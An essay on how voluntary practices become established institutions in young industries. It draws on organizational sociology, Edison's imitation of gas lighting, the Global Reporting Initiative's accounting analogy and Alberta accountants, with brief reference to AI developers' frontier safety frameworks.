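# How voluntary practices become established norms in new industries

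## What institutions are and who works to make them

Institutionalization is the process by which a practice that some organizations adopted by choice becomes the normal way to act, so that anyone who departs from it is penalized or at least expected to explain why. Sociologists of organizations have studied it since the late 1970s, in schools, hospitals, banks, wineries and the early car industry. Many practices never become norms because firms drop them when money is short, or keep the paperwork but stop following the practice. Whether voluntary practices become norms is a pressing question in young industries, where firms often write rules for themselves before any government does, as the companies that build the most capable AI models have been doing since 2023.

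### Practice, norm, rule, institution

Suppose a hypothetical maker of electric bicycle batteries begins driving a steel nail through one cell from every batch to see whether it catches fire. No law requires this. At this point the nail test is a practice, meaning something the firm does regularly but could stop at any time without telling anyone.

A few years later, most battery makers run the test, and the bicycle companies that buy from them expect it and will complain if they learn that a supplier skips it. This shared expectation, backed by disapproval, is a norm. A rule is a stated requirement that somebody has the standing to enforce, such as a clause in a purchase contract or a line in a technical standard. A rule can exist without a norm, as when a trade body prints one that its members ignore, and a norm can hold for decades without being written down.

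The nail test becomes an institution when people in the industry treat it as part of what making batteries is. New engineers learn it in their first week, and nobody on the board asks what it costs. A firm that dropped it would have to account for itself to buyers, insurers and its own staff, while a firm that keeps it has nothing to explain. In this sense an institution is a practice, rule or belief that people treat as the normal way to act and that is costly or awkward to depart from. (Everyday English uses the word for bodies such as universities and central banks. The sociologist's sense is wider, and takes in the handshake.)

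An institution doesn't have to be good. People might accept the nail test without question even if it misses the most common cause of battery fires, and a better test might never catch on.

### The field

A practice is normal among a particular set of people, which sociologists call a field. The usual definition comes from Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who in 1983 described a field as the organizations that together make up an "area of institutional life": suppliers, consumers, regulators, and firms that produce similar things. For the nail test, the field includes the cell makers and bicycle companies, as well as the insurers, the fire services, the safety regulator, and the consumer groups that campaign about fires in apartment blocks.

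Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), in *Theorizing Change*, stress that the members of a field deal directly with one another or meaningfully influence one another. Following the sociologist W. Richard Scott, they add that these dealings develop over time into shared systems of meaning, which define who belongs and how members should behave. A firm that wants its practice to spread therefore has to persuade others in the field as well as its competitors. A practice that everyone in one field takes for granted can be unknown in a neighboring field, where people looking for new practices can borrow it.

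### Legitimacy

The nail test gains legitimacy as it moves from practice to institution. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that what someone does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of the society around them, and most later researchers have followed this definition. Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy by what each is based on.

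Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. The bicycle companies approve of the nail test because fewer of their bicycles burn and fewer customers sue. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that the practice is right. Here, the judgment is that a manufacturer ought not to sell a cell that can set fire to somebody's hallway, whoever pays for the testing. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people understanding the practice and, at its strongest, taking it for granted. They know what the nail test is, and eventually cannot imagine a battery factory without one.

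These kinds of support are vulnerable to different pressures. If a supplier offers untested cells at half the price, pragmatic approval of the test may disappear within a quarter. Moral approval can survive the price cut, but people may still argue about whether the test protects anyone. Once people take the test for granted, nobody thinks to question it.

Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) went through 1,299 publications and conference papers for their review, *Organizational Legitimacy*, which refines this last point. It separates organizations that an audience has examined and found "proper" from those it has "accepted" without examining. Shoppers accept an old food company without thinking about whether it has a right to sell food, while state inspectors periodically consider that question. Even when the company passes, its standing is less secure with the inspectors than with shoppers,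 because it could fail the next inspection. The review also recalls the 1960s office saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. Managers had to justify buying from any other company, but not from IBM.

Besides "proper" and "accepted", Deephouse and colleagues identify two other states of legitimacy, "debated" and "illegitimate". They suggest that the debated state is unstable because people find it tiring to keep a question open, so most cases drift towards acceptance or rejection. They also amend Suchman's account by dropping "desirable", which blurs legitimacy with reputation and status, and by counting conformity with law and regulation as a separate criterion. They stress that the kinds of legitimacy can overlap. For example, early car makers entered their vehicles in public endurance contests, and a car that finished gave the whole industry a moral justification, made the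 unfamiliar machine easier to understand, and helped the winner sell cars.

Legitimacy has material consequences. British Columbia restricted access to its timber to contractors who could show that they and their subcontractors met acceptable safety standards, which made a safety practice a condition of doing business. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies that link legitimacy to survival. Non-profits in Toronto with more endorsements and ties to other organizations lasted longer, and American hospitals with stronger managerial and technical legitimacy were less likely to close. These findings are observational, and some of the effect may run the other way, since sound organizations attract endorsements. But the association appears in enough different settings that it is hard to attribute to reverse causation alone.

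Most of this research concerns the legitimacy of organizations, but practices can have legitimacy too, and each kind strengthens the other. For example, a test gains legitimacy when a respected firm runs it, and an unknown firm gains legitimacy by running a test that is already respected.

### Why new industries lack it

The founders of the first firms in a new industry must create a market, raise money from sceptics and hire people with no training in the work. Aldrich and Fiol (1994), in *Fools Rush In?*, argue that a lack of legitimacy makes each of these problems worse, and they distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Cognitive legitimacy is the degree to which people take a kind of business for granted. Restaurants have it, since banks, landlords and cooks all know what a restaurant is. A new industry lacks it at the start because people do not know what its firms do. Sociopolitical legitimacy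 is the degree to which officials, opinion leaders and the public see the business as conforming to recognized principles and accepted rules. It roughly combines what Suchman calls moral legitimacy with legal approval.

AcaWiki's summary of *Fools Rush In?* describes four levels at which founders can work on both. Within their own firm, they can use symbolic language and tell a consistent story that disguises how radical the venture is. Among competitors, they can converge on a dominant design and organize for collective action. With other industries, they can speak through third parties such as trade associations, and negotiate and compromise with the incumbents. In society at large, they can help set up courses of study, and market and lobby together.

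Aldrich and Fiol present all this as speculation because few researchers had studied industries that failed. This gap is serious. Without those histories, researchers cannot tell whether firms in failed industries also told consistent stories and formed trade associations. Deephouse and colleagues report a later study of solar energy producers by Walker, Schlosser and Deephouse (2014), in which firms in a barely formed industry set up collaborations quickly, contrary to what Aldrich and Fiol had predicted for such industries.

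Voluntary practices are hard to establish in a new industry. Outsiders do not understand the business, let alone the precautions it takes, and insiders have no agreed way of working that a precaution could become part of. The one advantage is that nobody has an older practice to defend.

The developers of advanced AI are in this position, and many have responded with a frontier safety framework, which is a published policy on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within a year. No law required these documents when the companies first wrote them. A framework usually centres on an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. The level of ability that triggers stronger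 safeguards is called a capability threshold. One common example is the ability to give real help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon.

### From the iron cage to institutional work

Early institutional theorists wrote little about the people who write such documents. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations win resources and survive partly by conforming to myths about what a proper organization looks like, whether or not conforming makes them more efficient. In 1983 DiMaggio and Powell revived Max Weber's image of the iron cage to explain why the organizations in a field grow alike. One mechanism they described is mimetic isomorphism, in which managers who do not know what to do copy others who seem to know. In both accounts, institutions shape organizations rather than the reverse.

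This older theory had two weaknesses. Gidley and Palmer (2021), in *Institutional Work*, say it treats people as prisoners of the cage or as "cultural dolts" who follow scripts, which does not describe most executives well. The theory also had trouble explaining change. If institutions govern what people do, it is not obvious how anyone overturns one or where a new one comes from.

In 1988 DiMaggio described the institutional entrepreneur, an actor that commits resources to creating or changing an institution in which it has an interest. He argued that new institutions arise when organized actors with enough resources see in them a chance to get something they value highly. Interest is essential to the idea. In the battery case, the obvious candidate is the manufacturer whose cells pass the nail test most easily. However sincere its concern about fires, a universal nail test would hurt its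 rivals more. Christine Oliver added in the early 1990s that organizations vary in how independently they respond to institutional pressure. She also listed conditions under which an established practice weakens or disappears, a process she called deinstitutionalization.

Lawrence and Suddaby (2006) brought these ideas together in *Institutions and Institutional Work*, defining institutional work as "the purposive action of individuals and organizations aimed at creating, maintaining and disrupting institutions". Because the action need only be "aimed at" these ends, a campaign that fails is as much institutional work as one that succeeds. Gidley and Palmer give the example of Uber in the Dutch taxi market, which Pelzer and colleagues (2019) analysed as failed institutional entrepreneurship; Uber failed more because of when and where it did its work than because of what it did. The definition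 also includes people who are not heroes. Much institutional work is routine, and much is collective, as when actors in quite different positions together changed Major League Baseball.

### Eighteen types of work

Lawrence and Suddaby built their classification from empirical studies published in three leading journals between 1990 and 2005. They sorted the actions that researchers had observed into 18 types: nine for creating institutions, six for maintaining them and three for disrupting them. The classification does not rank the types by how well they work, and critics have since complained that the whole concept is ill-defined.

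The nine types of work aimed at creating institutions fall into three groups. Advocacy, defining and vesting are openly political work on rules, rights and access to resources. Constructing identities, changing normative associations and constructing normative networks affect people's beliefs about who they are and what they should do. Mimicry, theorizing and educating affect the categories people use to understand the practice.

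| Type | What the actor does | In the battery case |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Mobilizes political and regulatory support by direct persuasion | Lobbies the safety regulator to require the nail test |
| Defining | Builds rules that settle who belongs and who has what status | Sets up a class of "certified" battery makers |
| Vesting | Creates rules that confer property rights | Gets licensed laboratories the sole right to issue certificates |
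| Constructing identities | Shapes how people see their own role in the field | Encourages battery engineers to think of themselves as a safety profession |
| Changing normative associations | Alters the moral meaning that people attach to a practice | Recasts skipping the test from thrift to negligence |
| Constructing normative networks | Links organizations into a peer group that monitors and judges its members | Forms a club of makers who review one another's results |
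| Mimicry | Ties the new practice to things people already take for granted | Presents the nail test as a crash test for batteries |
| Theorizing | Names categories and spells out chains of cause and effect | Defines "runaway cells" and explains how the test catches them |
| Educating | Gives people the skills and knowledge that the practice needs | Trains technicians to run the test and read the result |

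Mimicry differs from mimetic isomorphism, described in 1983. A manager who copies a competitor's nail test out of uncertainty is engaging in mimetic isomorphism, while an advocate uses mimicry by comparing the nail test to a crash test so that it seems familiar to people who have never seen a battery factory.

The maintaining types of work keep an existing institution going. They are enabling work, such as setting up and funding the bodies that administer the institution; policing; deterring; valorizing and demonizing, which means holding up good and bad examples in public; mythologizing the institution's past; and embedding and routinizing it in training and daily procedure. People can disrupt an institution by disconnecting rewards and penalties from it, detaching it from its moral foundations, or undermining the assumptions that make the alternatives look risky.

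Lawrence and Suddaby found few descriptions of institutional maintenance in the work they read, but researchers have since given it more attention. Gidley and Palmer reviewed 452 articles published between 2006 and 2019 and counted maintenance in 44 titles, creation in 28 and disruption in 12. Institutions evidently need more upkeep than they would if they were simply unquestioned habits.

### Where there are no rules yet

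Of the nine types of work that create institutions, mimicry and theorizing matter especially in a field that has no rules of its own, because several of the others depend on things the field may lack. Advocacy needs an official with powers over the matter, and defining and vesting need someone whose decisions about membership and rights others will accept. In a young industry, no one may have that authority, or those who have it may not have noticed the industry. A normative network needs firms that accept one another as peers, and educating needs a settled body of knowledge to teach.

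Mimicry and theorizing require much less. People arrive in a new field already knowing practices from older ones, and they can follow an argument about causes. A single firm can draw on both in a document it writes in a month, without anyone's permission. Both also directly address the lack of basic understanding that Aldrich and Fiol identify in new industries. A regulator can hardly require a test, or a buyer demand one, before somebody has explained what it is and what it is for.

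The pioneers of management consulting had to sell outside advice to firms that had never bought any. *Exploiting Institutional Change*, a working paper on the industry's beginnings, describes how such founders can theorize a new kind of organization as the "solution" to "problems" created by institutional change. It argues that they gain legitimacy when they also draw on established categories of outside expertise, as the early consultants did. The paper develops its predictions from the history of one industry, so it shows how this combination can work but not how often it does.

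Analogy and explanation come first only when a new industry has no authority over it, and some industries have had one from the start. Commercial nuclear power in the United States, for example, developed under a federal licensing body, so political work came first. Analogy and explanation also take few resources, so a rival who thinks the nail test is a waste of money can use them to argue against it. Neither gives anyone the power to punish a firm that stops testing.

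## Linking a new practice to a familiar one

Lawrence and Suddaby use "mimicry" to mean deliberately linking a new practice to an older one that is familiar to the people who must accept the new one. A battery maker who presents the nail test to bicycle buyers as a crash test is practicing mimicry, because the buyers have seen films of crash-test dummies. Comparing the nail test to the puncture tests that manufacturers run on helicopter fuel tanks would be just as accurate, but bicycle buyers don't know about those tests.

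A firm can liken a new practice to a familiar one mostly through words, for example by calling its test a "crash test" without changing the test. It can also build the likeness into the product, as in the shape of a lamp or the headings of a report. This costs more than changing the words, but people encounter the likeness every time they use the product, even if nobody has told them about the comparison.

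### Mimicry and copying the leaders

Mimetic isomorphism also involves copying, but managers copy an organization much like their own, while mimicry borrows features from a different kind of thing. Beckert (2010) summarizes the classic argument about isomorphism as a sequence in which a model first becomes institutionalized and then spreads, making organizations increasingly alike. A practice must already have some prestige before uncertain managers will copy it. Mimicry is useful before that point, when advocates have to borrow prestige from something else. Mimetic isomorphism can then follow mimicry. An advocate might persuade the first few battery makers with the crash-test comparison, and the rest might then copy those few without considering crash tests at all.

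The literature does not use "mimicry" consistently. In *Theorizing Change*, it means the copying of admired adopters. Exemplary organizations take up an idea and seem to profit, which gives the idea legitimacy, and others follow in the hope of similar benefits. This is close to mimetic isomorphism and quite different from what Lawrence and Suddaby mean by the term. The article's account of "nesting" new ideas within prevailing norms is nearer to their sense, although the advocate appeals to a field's values and need not have a concrete model in mind.

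Even for the better-known concept, mimetic diffusion, the evidence is uncertain. Slides from a 2014 session of the European Group for Organizational Studies, EGOS (2014), describe it as a "black box". Researchers who see a practice spreading often do not know whether adopters copied it or chose it on technical grounds. They may also credit copying with an effect that came from coercion or professional norms, a problem for which the slides cite the sociologists Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein. Adopters also rarely copy a practice completely. The same difficulties apply to claims that mimicry made a practice succeed, because people may have accepted the new practice for reasons other than its visible likeness to a familiar one.

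### How an advocate builds the likeness

An advocate first chooses a familiar practice as a model, and the right choice depends on the audience. A comparison to crash tests suits people who buy bicycles. Insurers might respond better to the fire ratings that builders use for doors. The model should also be one the audience respects, which is presumably part of why AI developers later turned to the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

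The advocate then copies only the features people recognize. People know a crash test by its star rating, slow-motion film and independent laboratory, so the battery maker provides all three. Hardly anyone knows how crash engineers calibrate their sensors, so the battery maker can calibrate its own however it likes.

A new practice's likeness to a familiar one reassures people, and it becomes useful when they can apply skills and categories they already have. A shopper who has compared cars by their star ratings can compare batteries the same way, and a laboratory that certifies bicycle helmets already has the cameras, inspectors and contract forms to certify a new product. People then have less to learn, and so fewer reasons to delay adopting the practice.

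Once adoption of the new practice is secure, its advocates can depart from the familiar practice it was modeled on. Battery makers, for example, might add a test for slow overheating, which has no counterpart in a car crash. Advocates who make such changes early lose the benefit of familiarity, but if they wait, buyers may come to regard the star ratings as the whole point and resist any change to them.

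Real cases are less orderly than this. Edison worked on several of these steps at once, and the organizers of sustainability reporting began changing their model within a few years of adopting it.

### Edison's electric light

When Thomas Edison took up electric lighting in 1878, New York already had a working gas lighting system. Companies made the gas from coal in central works, piped it under the streets and charged customers for the amount recorded by meters on their premises. Householders knew how to light a gas jet and turn it down. Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas argue in their historical study *When Innovations Meet Institutions* (2001) that Edison won acceptance for electric light by designing it to resemble this system, even where the resemblance had no technical benefit.

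According to the history journal Commonplace, Edison was reading about the gas industry in 1878, when his light bulb was still little more than an idea. He walked the streets and filled hundreds of notebook pages with details of how people used gas and how the companies metered it. He wrote in one notebook entry that his object was an "exact imitation of all done by gas".

Edison also imitated the brightness of gaslight. Arc lamps, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods, already lit some streets and large halls, but they were far too bright for a parlor. Edison wanted "a small light having the mildness of gas", and his standard lamp gave about 16 candlepower, roughly as much as a good gas jet. Hargadon later wrote in *Designing The Revolution*, a piece for the public radio station CapRadio, that Edison worked to minimize the differences from gas instead of making his light as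 technically superior as he could. One favorable newspaper reviewer reported that nobody could tell the bulb from a gas lamp from the street.

Gas customers could also turn each jet on and off separately, which was much harder to imitate. Engineers usually wired arc lamps in series, so that one current ran through all of them. Edison had to wire his lamps in parallel, giving each its own path between two mains, and many small lamps in parallel draw a large total current. The loss in the mains made this expensive. If the lamps need a total power P at a voltage V, the current is P/V, and mains with resistance r waste (P/V)² × r as heat. Doubling the voltage therefore cuts the waste to a quarter, or lets the company use a quarter of the copper for the same waste. But a lamp that draws the same power at twice the voltage must have four times the resistance. The wish to match gas thus led Edison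 to his most important technical decision, which was to use a long, thin filament with a resistance of more than a hundred ohms when other inventors were working with burners of a few ohms.

Other features were costly without posing such an interesting problem:

- Edison generated current at a central station, as gas companies made gas at a central works, although he could sell a factory or a rich household its own generator and did so profitably.
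- He buried his mains. Telegraph, telephone and arc-light companies strung their wires on poles, which was far cheaper, while Edison's crews dug up lower Manhattan to lay more than a dozen miles of insulated copper.
- He charged by use, which required a meter that nobody had yet invented. His version sent a small fraction of the current through a jar with zinc plates, and an employee took the plates away and weighed them to work out the bill. Customers paid nothing for the first few months after the station opened.
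- He proposed to use the gas fixtures that people already had on their walls and ceilings.

Edison's New York company took its charter under the state's gas statutes, and city officials were used to letting gas companies lay pipes beneath the streets. The company still had to win over the aldermen before burying its mains, but they had granted that kind of permission many times.

Edison's Pearl Street station began service in September 1882. Hargadon and Douglas call his approach robust design. A design is robust in their sense if its concrete details let people immediately connect a new thing to things they understand and know how to use, without limiting what it can become later. The designer decides which details to present as new, which to present as old and which to hide. Edison hid much of the system from customers, who saw a lamp on a familiar bracket, received a bill for what they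 had used and did not need to know anything about dynamos.

The second half of the definition is harder to satisfy. A bulb that resembled gaslight perfectly but could never do anything else would have been familiar without being robust. Edison's mains carried current for any purpose, and within a few years customers were running motors on them. Manufacturers later made much brighter bulbs. Utilities kept the metered bill through all these changes, and most households still get one.

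Hargadon draws a lesson for green technology from the case. He compares Edison's method to the industrial designer Raymond Loewy's principle of looking for the "most advanced yet acceptable" version of a product. His example is third-party ownership, in which the customer does not own the new equipment. Hargadon expects customers to accept making less money than they would as owners in exchange for avoiding the initial cost and the long-term uncertainty. Like Edison's dim bulb, this arrangement sacrifices some of the technology's advantage so that more people will adopt it.

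### Sustainability reports and company accounts

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) used Edison's method to establish a practice rather than to sell a product, which makes it a closer parallel to the voluntary rules of new industries. The GRI is a non-profit founded in 1997 to persuade companies to publish regular reports on their environmental and social effects. At the time few companies did, and those that did chose their own topics and measures, so readers could not compare the reports.

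The organizers of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) took company accounts as their model. Listed companies already published a financial report every year, prepared under common standards and checked by an outside auditor. The GRI proposed that they report in the same way on their combined financial, environmental and social results, which business writers had begun to call the triple bottom line. That phrase also borrows from accounting, where the bottom line shows the profit. The GRI would set the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American accounts.

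The model let companies reuse their yearly reporting cycle and the staff who already collected figures from distant plants. Finance directors who had never thought about river pollution already understood basic concepts such as the reporting period. Accounting firms could offer to check the new reports much as they checked financial reports.

Etzion and Ferraro (2010), in *The Role of Analogy in the Institutionalization of Sustainability Reporting*, analyzed how the GRI used this comparison. Their evidence comes from a single case, in which an organization deliberately tried to institutionalize a practice in an emerging field. They propose that an analogy works through two mechanisms, which matter at different times. Early on, it is mainly normative. The advocate stresses how similar the new practice is to an existing institution, so that adopting it looks like conforming and the practice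 gains legitimacy. Companies at this stage adopt the practice mainly because they expect to benefit from it.

Once the field has begun to accept the new practice, its designers can also use the analogy to work out what the practice should contain. They learn as much from where the familiar practice doesn't fit as from where it does.

Successive editions of the GRI's guidelines illustrate the change. The GRI issued a draft in 1999 and the first full version in 2000, which borrowed principles directly from accounting. One was the going-concern principle, which assumes that an organization will continue to operate for the foreseeable future. Another was conservatism, which in accounting means recording losses promptly and gains only when they are reasonably sure. The GRI applied it by telling companies to claim credit only for achievements that were directly their own.

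The 2002 edition no longer listed these two principles and added two others that have no equivalent in financial accounting. Inclusiveness required companies to consult the people affected by their activities, and sustainability context called for them to compare their figures with wider limits, such as how much water a river basin can supply.

In its 2006 guidelines, the GRI used a central accounting term that managers already knew, "material," to ask them for information that financial reporting never had. In accounting, a fact is material if leaving it out could change investors' decisions. The guidelines treated a topic as material if it reflected the company's significant economic, environmental or social impacts, or if it would substantially influence the decisions of stakeholders, who included employees and neighbors as well as investors. Under this definition, a chemical leak could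 be material even if it was too small to affect the share price.

Reporting did spread. IESE Business School (2011), where Ferraro taught, wrote that the sustainability report had become as much a part of corporate life as the annual financial report, and gave much of the credit to the GRI, whose guidelines it called the de facto industry standard. *The pre-history of sustainability reporting* likewise describes reporting as standard practice, at least among large companies, and the GRI as central to making it so. It quotes a 2011 publication by the accounting firm KPMG, which called reporting "the de facto law for business" and said that companies not yet doing it were under significant pressure to start. KPMG had an interest in saying so, because it earns fees from this kind of work. Still, such pressure is a sign that reporting had become an institution.

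### When the model misleads

Edison's phonograph contrasts with his light bulb. When he listed its likely uses in 1878, he put letter writing and dictation first, treating the machine as a kind of mechanical stenographer, and put reproducing music further down. Businesses tried it for dictation without much enthusiasm. It found a mass market in the 1890s, after owners of coin-operated machines began charging people to hear songs. Office dictation was familiar, but linking the phonograph to it directed attention to a job that the machine did badly and human stenographers did well.

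By the time Edison opposed alternating current, which could travel much farther than his low-voltage direct current, he had patents and equipment to protect. These explain his opposition well enough without assuming that he made a similar error by following the model of the gasworks. The two systems were alike in that gas companies built their works in the cities they served, and Edison's direct current also had to come from a station near its customers.

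People can also miss what is new about a practice when it follows a familiar model. The outside check on a sustainability report is often much narrower than a financial audit, but a reader who sees tables of figures, a reporting period and a signed statement from an accounting firm may assume the report is as reliable as audited accounts. Sustainability reporting was also voluntary for most companies in the GRI's early years, while the law required listed companies to publish their accounts.

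The form also hides the lack of a common unit. Accountants can combine a company's sales, wages and rent into a profit or loss because they measure all three in money, but nobody has an agreed way to add tonnes of carbon dioxide to workplace injuries. In 2004 the philosophers Wayne Norman and Chris MacDonald objected that a company using the triple bottom line could list many social facts about itself but would have no social profit or loss to write on the last line. Much of the phrase's appeal comes from its suggestion of a calculation as firm as the financial one, though a defender could reply, with some truth, that nobody takes it literally.

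An advocate who models a new practice on a familiar one may also import its faults. Financial accounts cover what a company owns or controls, which makes sense for investors who want to know what their shares are worth. Applied to the environment, the same boundary leaves out pollution by independent suppliers, which can be most of the pollution for a clothing brand. The yearly cycle is also a problem, because a company can report a small improvement every year while the groundwater beneath its plant gets steadily worse. The sustainability-context principle was partly a remedy for this sort of problem, and the GRI later wrote separate guidance on where a report's boundary should lie. A group that had started with the state of the environment instead of financial reporting might not have needed either the principle or the guidance.

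Advocates also cannot control the reputation of the familiar practice. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed at the end of 2001 after it became clear that its audited accounts were badly misleading. The GRI published its second edition a few months later. For a while, comparing a new practice to audited accounts did little to recommend it, but both financial reporting and the analogy survived the scandal.

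### Whether the likeness caused adoption

Researchers chose both cases knowing how they ended. Electric light replaced gas, and large companies now publish sustainability reports. Every invention resembles something older, so anyone can find such a resemblance after a success. A fair test would also count practices that failed despite having a good familiar model, which neither study does.

In Edison's case, there is good evidence that the resemblance to gas was deliberate. His notebooks show that he set out to imitate gas before he had a working system, and he paid heavily for some of the likenesses. This evidence shows what Edison believed about his customers, but not what persuaded them. Some of his choices also had other justifications. Buried mains were safer than wires on poles, and in 1884 New York's legislature ordered companies in large cities to put their wires underground.

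Other electric lights offer a rough comparison. Charles Brush's arc lamps, which lit part of Broadway from December 1880, were blinding compared with gaslight, yet cities bought many of them. Mills and factories bought Edison's own stand-alone generators, which had no mains and no meter. These customers evidently did not need electricity to look like the gas system. They wanted strong light outdoors, or a light without an open flame in a room full of cotton dust. *The New York Times*, whose offices were among the first that Pearl Street served, praised the new lamps because, unlike gas, they were steady and gave off little heat. Edison did not rely on resemblance alone, and Commonplace notes that he compiled tables of economic comparisons meant to prove electric light superior.

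So the likeness to gas probably mattered less to people with an urgent use for electric light than to those who were content with gas, such as householders and office tenants. It may have affected officials most clearly. A company chartered as a gas company could ask the aldermen for permission to dig, as gas companies did, and the Pearl Street station could not have been built without that permission.

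The case for the GRI's analogy is weaker in one respect, because reporting was already spreading before the first guidelines appeared. KPMG's surveys found that 35 percent of the world's 250 largest companies published environmental reports in 1999. By 2011, 95 percent published reports on corporate responsibility, a broader category. Over the same years, campaigners pressed companies to disclose more, and a 2001 French law required listed companies to publish social and environmental information. Some of this growth would surely have happened even if the GRI had never mentioned accounting.

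The analogy with financial reporting explains the form of the reports better than the decision to publish them. Companies under pressure to disclose something could have held public meetings, opened their plants to inspectors or answered campaigners' questions one at a time. Most instead produced a yearly document with standard indicators, often with a statement from an accounting firm. People who had financial reporting in mind would be likely to choose this format, and it is hard to see why campaigners or legislators would have chosen it without that model.

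## Explaining why a new practice is needed and works

A battery maker can make the nail test easy to recognize by calling it a crash test, but the comparison with cars doesn't explain why a competitor whose batteries have never caught fire should destroy good cells. Somebody has to explain what makes batteries burn and how the test prevents fires. Sociologists call this theorizing. The idea comes from a 1993 article by David Strang and John Meyer, who suggested that people must theorize a practice before it can spread widely. As *Theorizing Change* summarizes their definition, theorizing means defining abstract categories and spelling out chains of cause and effect.

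Theorizing a practice, which means explaining why it is needed and why it works, can be simple. An engineer can do this for the nail test in one paragraph of a trade magazine, and it still counts as theorizing if the explanation is wrong.

### How an account travels without contact

Suppose the nail test began after a fire at one battery factory. The engineers there know that a worn blade left metal dust in some of the cells, and that a colleague in quality control put a nail through a few leftover cells to see what would happen. This story gives a manufacturer in another country no reason to adopt the test, because its machines and quality department are different.

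The engineers theorize the test when they leave out the blade and the colleague and write that any densely packed lithium cell can short-circuit internally, and that some cells then burn. "Densely packed lithium cell" is an abstract category that covers cells in many factories. A manufacturer that has never met the engineers can check whether its own cells belong to that category, and therefore whether the explanation applies to them.

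This differs from the usual view of how practices spread. In 1991 Strang, quoted in a working paper by Heinze on how policies spread, defined diffusion as any process in which earlier adoption of a practice changes the probability that the remaining members of a population will adopt it. But two manufacturers who take up the nail test after reading the same textbook may not have influenced each other. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) compares such behavior to an audience's. People applaud at the end of a speech without waiting for their neighbors because they have all learned when to applaud. Booing is taboo, so it spreads by contagion from those who dare to start. A practice with a widely accepted explanation can spread as applause does, without adopters influencing one another.

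Abstraction also discards details, some of which may have made the practice work. If the magazine article doesn't mention that the cells were fully charged, a distant reader may test them half empty and see nothing burn. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) attribute changes in a practice as it spreads to how well it fits its adopters technically, culturally and politically. A maker of larger cells might need a thicker nail, and a production manager who would lose authority over shipments might agree to the test only if the results are advisory, but both firms would tell a buyer that they run the nail test.

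### A failing and its remedy

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker wrote in 1996 that theorizing requires advocates to specify a general failing in how organizations work and justify the new practice as the remedy. The failing must be general because a fault in one factory gives only that factory a reason to act. An advocate of the nail test might say that battery makers measure how much charge a cell holds but never find out what it does when it fails. The justification can be pragmatic (the test saves money on recalls) or moral (nobody should sell a cell without knowing this).

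A full causal account of the nail test might run as follows:

1. Manufacturing leaves small flaws in some cells, such as specks of metal.
2. A flaw can let the two electrodes touch, and the current that rushes through the contact heats the cell.
3. In some cells the heat starts chemical reactions that produce more heat, until the cell burns. The advocate calls these runaway cells.
4. A nail also connects the electrodes, so a runaway cell burns when a technician drives a nail through it.
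5. A maker who tests one cell from every batch will therefore find the batches that contain runaway cells.
6. If the maker scraps those batches, fewer bicycles burn.

The fifth step may be false, though each step sounds reasonable and a busy buyer would probably accept the whole chain. If the tendency to burn comes from the cell's design, every cell in the batch shares it, and driving a nail through one cell is enough to reveal it. If only a fraction *p* of the cells have the tendency, the chance that a random sample of *n* cells from a large batch includes at least one such cell is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one cell in a hundred has it, testing a single cell has a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. To have a 95 percent chance, the maker would have to destroy 299 cells from every batch.

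Spelling out each step in the argument for a new practice lets critics find the weak step more easily than they could in a slogan or a comparison to crash tests. But advocates usually publish much shorter versions, and many audiences never ask for the rest. An AI developer's if-then commitment also depends on a multi-step argument, since it ties a category of model to a remedy.

### Accountants in Alberta

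In 1977, chartered accountants in Alberta, Canada, mostly handled audits, taxes and insolvencies. By 1997, their professional bodies presented them as business advisers and endorsed "multidisciplinary practices", firms in which accountants worked alongside consultants and, in principle, lawyers. *Theorizing Change* traces how accountants justified this change to one another.

Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings worked mainly from the archives of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants and its provincial counterpart, the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Alberta. They read 21 years of annual reports and presidents' messages, along with council minutes, committee reports, examination syllabi and advertisements. They marked passages about accountants as business advisers, ordered them by date, and considered how a reader was likely to respond to each phrase. They also interviewed 25 people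 and asked them to check the chronology but not the interpretation.

The change began with the largest international firms, which numbered eight in 1978 and five twenty years later. These firms employed more than two-thirds of the accountants in public practice and were already selling consulting to global clients. They could have ignored the institutes, but many of their auditors felt committed to the profession, and the firms found that a request to the government looked less self-serving when it came from an association.

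In 1980, a partner in one of these firms, then president of the Alberta institute, set up a committee on the subject. In its report the next year, the committee called multidisciplinary work practical, desirable and a natural stage in the profession's history. It never defined "multidisciplinary" and said almost nothing about what was wrong with existing firms. Its chairman said the report "sank without a trace". The researchers think one likely reason is that the committee proposed a change without explaining what problem it would solve.

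In 1986 a national committee described the problem in a document that accountants called the Rainbow Report. The committee warned that information technology and doubts about the value of the traditional audit were dramatically changing the accountant's role, and that the whole profession would suffer if it did not adapt. Its proposals were much milder than its warnings. It divided services into core ones that every firm provided, such as tax and accounting, and elective ones. It excluded marketing advice, corporate strategy and similar services for the time being, though the profession might add them later. A sole practitioner could read this and conclude that the profession was in danger but that her own work would stay the same.

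The Alberta institute was still unenthusiastic. More than 90 percent of the province's accounting firms had fewer than five professionals, and few cared much about consulting. When the institute surveyed opinion for its own plan, published in 1989, 53 percent of respondents were increasingly concerned that competition might be overriding professional standards. A committee member recalled that many in smaller firms felt the big firms were harming the accountant's title, which to them "was the entry to business".

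These worries explain why the institutes relied so heavily on moral argument. The profitability of consulting would not reassure accountants who feared that commerce was corrupting the profession. The leaders wrote instead about service, saying that clients were asking for broader help and that accountants had the training and integrity to give it. The national president's message for 1990 even connected the profession's change of attitude with Canada's future prosperity. From 1992 the institutes advertised accountants' trustworthiness together with their wider business skills.

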